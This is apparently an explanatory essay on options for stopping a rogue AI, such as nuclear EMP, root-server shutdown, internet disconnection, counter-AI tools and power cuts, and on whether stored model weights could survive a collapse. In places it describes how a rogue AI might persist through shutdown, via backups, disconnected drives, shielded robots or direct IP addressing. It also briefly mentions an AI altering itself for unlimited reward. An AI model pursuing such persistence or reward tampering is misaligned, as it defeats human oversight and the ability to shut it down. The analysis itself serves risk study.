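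The fastest part of the pulse from a nuclear explosion in space, called E1, induces high voltages in wires and other conductors. At its strongest it reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a short conductor could pick up a damaging voltage:

50,000 volts per metre × 0.01 metres = 500 volts

Five hundred volts is enough to destroy small components connected to a one-centimetre antenna. Longer wires collect more energy, so equipment on long cables is more vulnerable. But a building with metal siding and no windows weakens the field about tenfold, which would cut the 500 volts to 50. Concrete, masonry and the circuits that guard modern electronics against static shocks also give some protection. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know how much damage a real attack would do without carrying one out.

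Each explosion would also cover less ground than people often assume. The pulse could reach more than a million square kilometres, but it would exceed three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it at that strength would take:

150,000,000 × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

The atmosphere would need time to recover between nearby explosions, and nobody knows how long. An attack on a few known data centres would take far fewer weapons, but the attackers would have better options in that case.

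Vermeer thinks the pulse would be worth considering only under four conditions. It would have to do enough damage to the equipment the AI relied on. The United States would need enough suitable warheads and the means to deliver them. Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look exactly like a first strike. And the pulse would have to harm the AI's ability to pursue its aims more than it harmed humanity's ability to survive and respond. He considers it extremely unlikely that all four could be met, especially if the effect had to be worldwide.

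He warns that if the AI could continue through shielded robots, or if somebody or something could restore it from backups, the attack would have crippled the computers, communications and power grids that people needed to fight it. An unplugged drive in a cupboard would probably survive the pulse, because it has no long cables attached and may be inside several layers of building. A power grid is more exposed because it has thousands of kilometres of wire. The weapon would therefore be much better at destroying the systems that keep people alive than at destroying dormant models.

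Vermeer's other two options, shutting down the internet's root name servers and physically disconnecting the internet, could slow an AI's spread but would also not remove it from any disk. The root name servers help computers turn names into numerical addresses, and nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. Shutting them down could break most name lookups after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables.

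The special AI tools would spread from machine to machine and either use up the computing power the rogue AI would otherwise use or delete the rogue AI. This is the only one of Vermeer's options that targets the files, and he thinks it is more likely to work than the others, although it is highly speculative and people might lose control of the tools too. The tools could not reach a copy on a disconnected drive.

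#### Who pays for the power cut

When specific targets are known, Vermeer suggests cutting power to a cluster of data centres or a region instead. Disconnecting a cluster mainly affects the people who use its services, but disconnecting a region also stops its pumps, refrigerators and medical equipment.

A regional power cut would affect people before it stopped the AI. Homes lose electricity immediately, while a large data centre switches to batteries and generators and may run for another day or two. Stopping the AI at once would also require turning off the generators, which probably means getting into the building or persuading its operators. Anyone who could do that may not need to cut off the region at all. A worldwide power cut would be even more disproportionate, since data centres of all kinds use only about 2 per cent of the world's electricity.

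A government might accept the harm from a severe blackout if it thought the alternative was permanent loss of control to an AI. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to earlier RAND research, argues that people who had lost control to an AI would probably never regain it. But a blackout could have a lasting benefit only if people used the time to find the copies of the AI or secure the machines that could run them.

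Losing AI would also do more harm as people come to rely on it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a fully automated economy in which the AI stops working, perhaps because it has altered itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything useful. By then, the AI has replaced human-designed machines with robot factories that people can neither operate nor maintain. People would have to rebuild with their own labour, possibly from a primitive level and amid violent conflict, and the paper leaves open whether humanity would recover. Deliberately switching off the same AI would have the same effect. At present most of the economy could run without AI, so a government would find it easier to decide to switch AI off now than later.

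### Would survivors revive a stored model?

In December 2025, MacAskill raised the concern that a safe and very useful AI model could be lost in a collapse, so that the survivors' descendants would have to invent advanced AI again and face its dangers a second time. He calls this extra danger "Sisyphus risk", after the figure in Greek myth who must push the same boulder uphill for ever. Most people who discuss the survival of stored AI have the opposite fear, that a dangerous model will outlast humanity.

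His formula for the total risk is:

total risk = p + (1 − p) × q × p₂

Here p is the chance of an existential catastrophe the first time, q is the chance that a civilisation that avoided it later falls back by a century or more, and p₂ is the risk in the second attempt. If p and p₂ are 17 per cent and q is 10 per cent, the total risk is about 18.4 per cent. Most of the extra 1.4 points would disappear if survivors could switch the old, safe AI back on, because p₂ would then be much lower.

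He thinks the chance of doing that is very small, for three reasons. Drives decay without power and maintenance. Even if the files survived, the computers and software needed to run them might not. And a collapse that killed 90 to 99 per cent of people would kill most of the few researchers who know in practice how to make AI safe.

MacAskill says he relied heavily on AI to draft the piece, so its technical claims need checking. He is about right that an unpowered flash drive may lose data after a few years, though a lightly used one could last much longer. He is too pessimistic in saying that hard drives often need clean-room work after decades of disuse, since Iron Mountain could still read most of its 1990s drives. However, *Aging tracks created through an all-digital workflow aren't guaranteed to play back* reports the company's warning that drives archived according to the best advice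 of their time may now be no easier to play than 40-year-old tape.

His account of ageing hardware is reasonable for an abandoned data hall but not for sealed spares, which could last for decades. He also mentions licences that require a connection to the manufacturer, but he leaves out encryption, which is a bigger obstacle. The weights of a superintelligent model would be among the most closely guarded files in the world, so a surviving copy might be useless without a key. Encryption therefore supports his conclusion better than disk decay does.

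#### Copying the data onward

Several readers thought he was too pessimistic. One replied that no single device needs to last, because people can move the data from one device to the next, much as DNA outlasts each person by passing from parents to children. The loss rates support this. Suppose somebody keeps a copy on each of three hard drives and replaces all three drives every ten years. At the constant failure rate from Iron Mountain's drives, each drive has about a 7 per cent chance of failing within a decade, and the chance that all three fail is about 0.04 per cent. Over a century, the chance of keeping the model is 99.6 per cent. If nobody touched the three drives for a century, the chance that at least one good copy remained would be between 23 and 86 per cent.

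The calculation depends on a supply of new drives and on people in every generation being willing to copy the weights. Salvaged drives would already have aged, and one careless generation could lose everything. Copying is easy in a society that still has computers but close to impossible in one whose technology has fallen back a century, because it could not make new drives.

#### Outlasting the recovery

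MacAskill defines a setback as a loss of at least 100 years of technology, and rebuilding could take longer than the original progress did. Another reader took the loss to be just 100 years, expected recovery to take less than a century, and thought hard drives could last that long. A population reduced by 99.9 per cent would need about 690 years to regain its former size at 1 per cent growth, although technology could recover before the population did. If recovery did take a century, some drives would probably still be readable, but scarcely any of the GPUs would work.

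The same reader made the stronger point that a small book might hold the main ideas behind modern AI, if its readers were prepared to work out the details. Good paper lasts for centuries, and people can read it without a machine. A printed book could help them build a new model sooner, though it could not restore any particular old one. MacAskill himself recommends printing the most important research on AI safety.

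#### Using the machines that still work

A third reply was that survivors would actively maintain the weights. For the first couple of decades they could run the AI on existing hardware, ask it how to preserve itself, move the weights from flash to hard drives and later to something more durable, and work out the minimum equipment needed to keep a few copies running. The reader thought this would very likely succeed.

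This is the best of the replies, because it doesn't depend on anything surviving untouched for a century. A few dozen GPUs, with the spares well sealed, might keep one eight-GPU server running for 50 years. It would work best after a pandemic, when the equipment is intact and tens of thousands of skilled people are alive. After a nuclear war, it might work in an undamaged country that had an unlocked copy of the weights. But the survivors would have to start within a few years, while also trying to grow food.

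#### Decoding old drives

Other survivors might have no working machines, but their descendants would have strong reasons to read the old drives. One reader pointed out that anyone who knew which technologies had succeeded before could make a fortune, and that historians would be fascinated. Curiosity alone was enough for people to recover the Unix tape after 51 years.

A later civilisation with a strong motive to recover the weights could overcome some kinds of damage but not others. It might read a hard disk's platters long after the motor had seized, but it could not restore charge that had leaked from a flash cell or guess a strong encryption key. Reading terabytes from a bare platter would take equipment almost as precise as the original drive. A society able to build that equipment could probably make fairly advanced computers, so it would recover the old model only when it was already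 well on the way to building its own. That could still be early enough to learn how the old model was made safe before finishing the new one.

#### Robots that don't need farms

In the last of these replies, a reader questioned whether the collapse would happen at all. The reader argued that once AI and robots could do human work, pandemics could not destroy them, and that they would need mining and energy but no agriculture. A few systems could also hold the practical knowledge of almost every trade. The reader therefore thought MacAskill's illustrative 10 per cent chance of a setback was too high, at least for pandemics.

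This argument concerns AI that stays switched on, so storage tests can't settle it. The argument is sound for a pandemic that comes after capable robots are common, since the robots could run the grid while people recovered. It is much weaker for a grid failure, because robots would stop when their batteries ran out, while a farmer could keep working with an ox. Robots offer no protection now because existing ones can't yet do the work.
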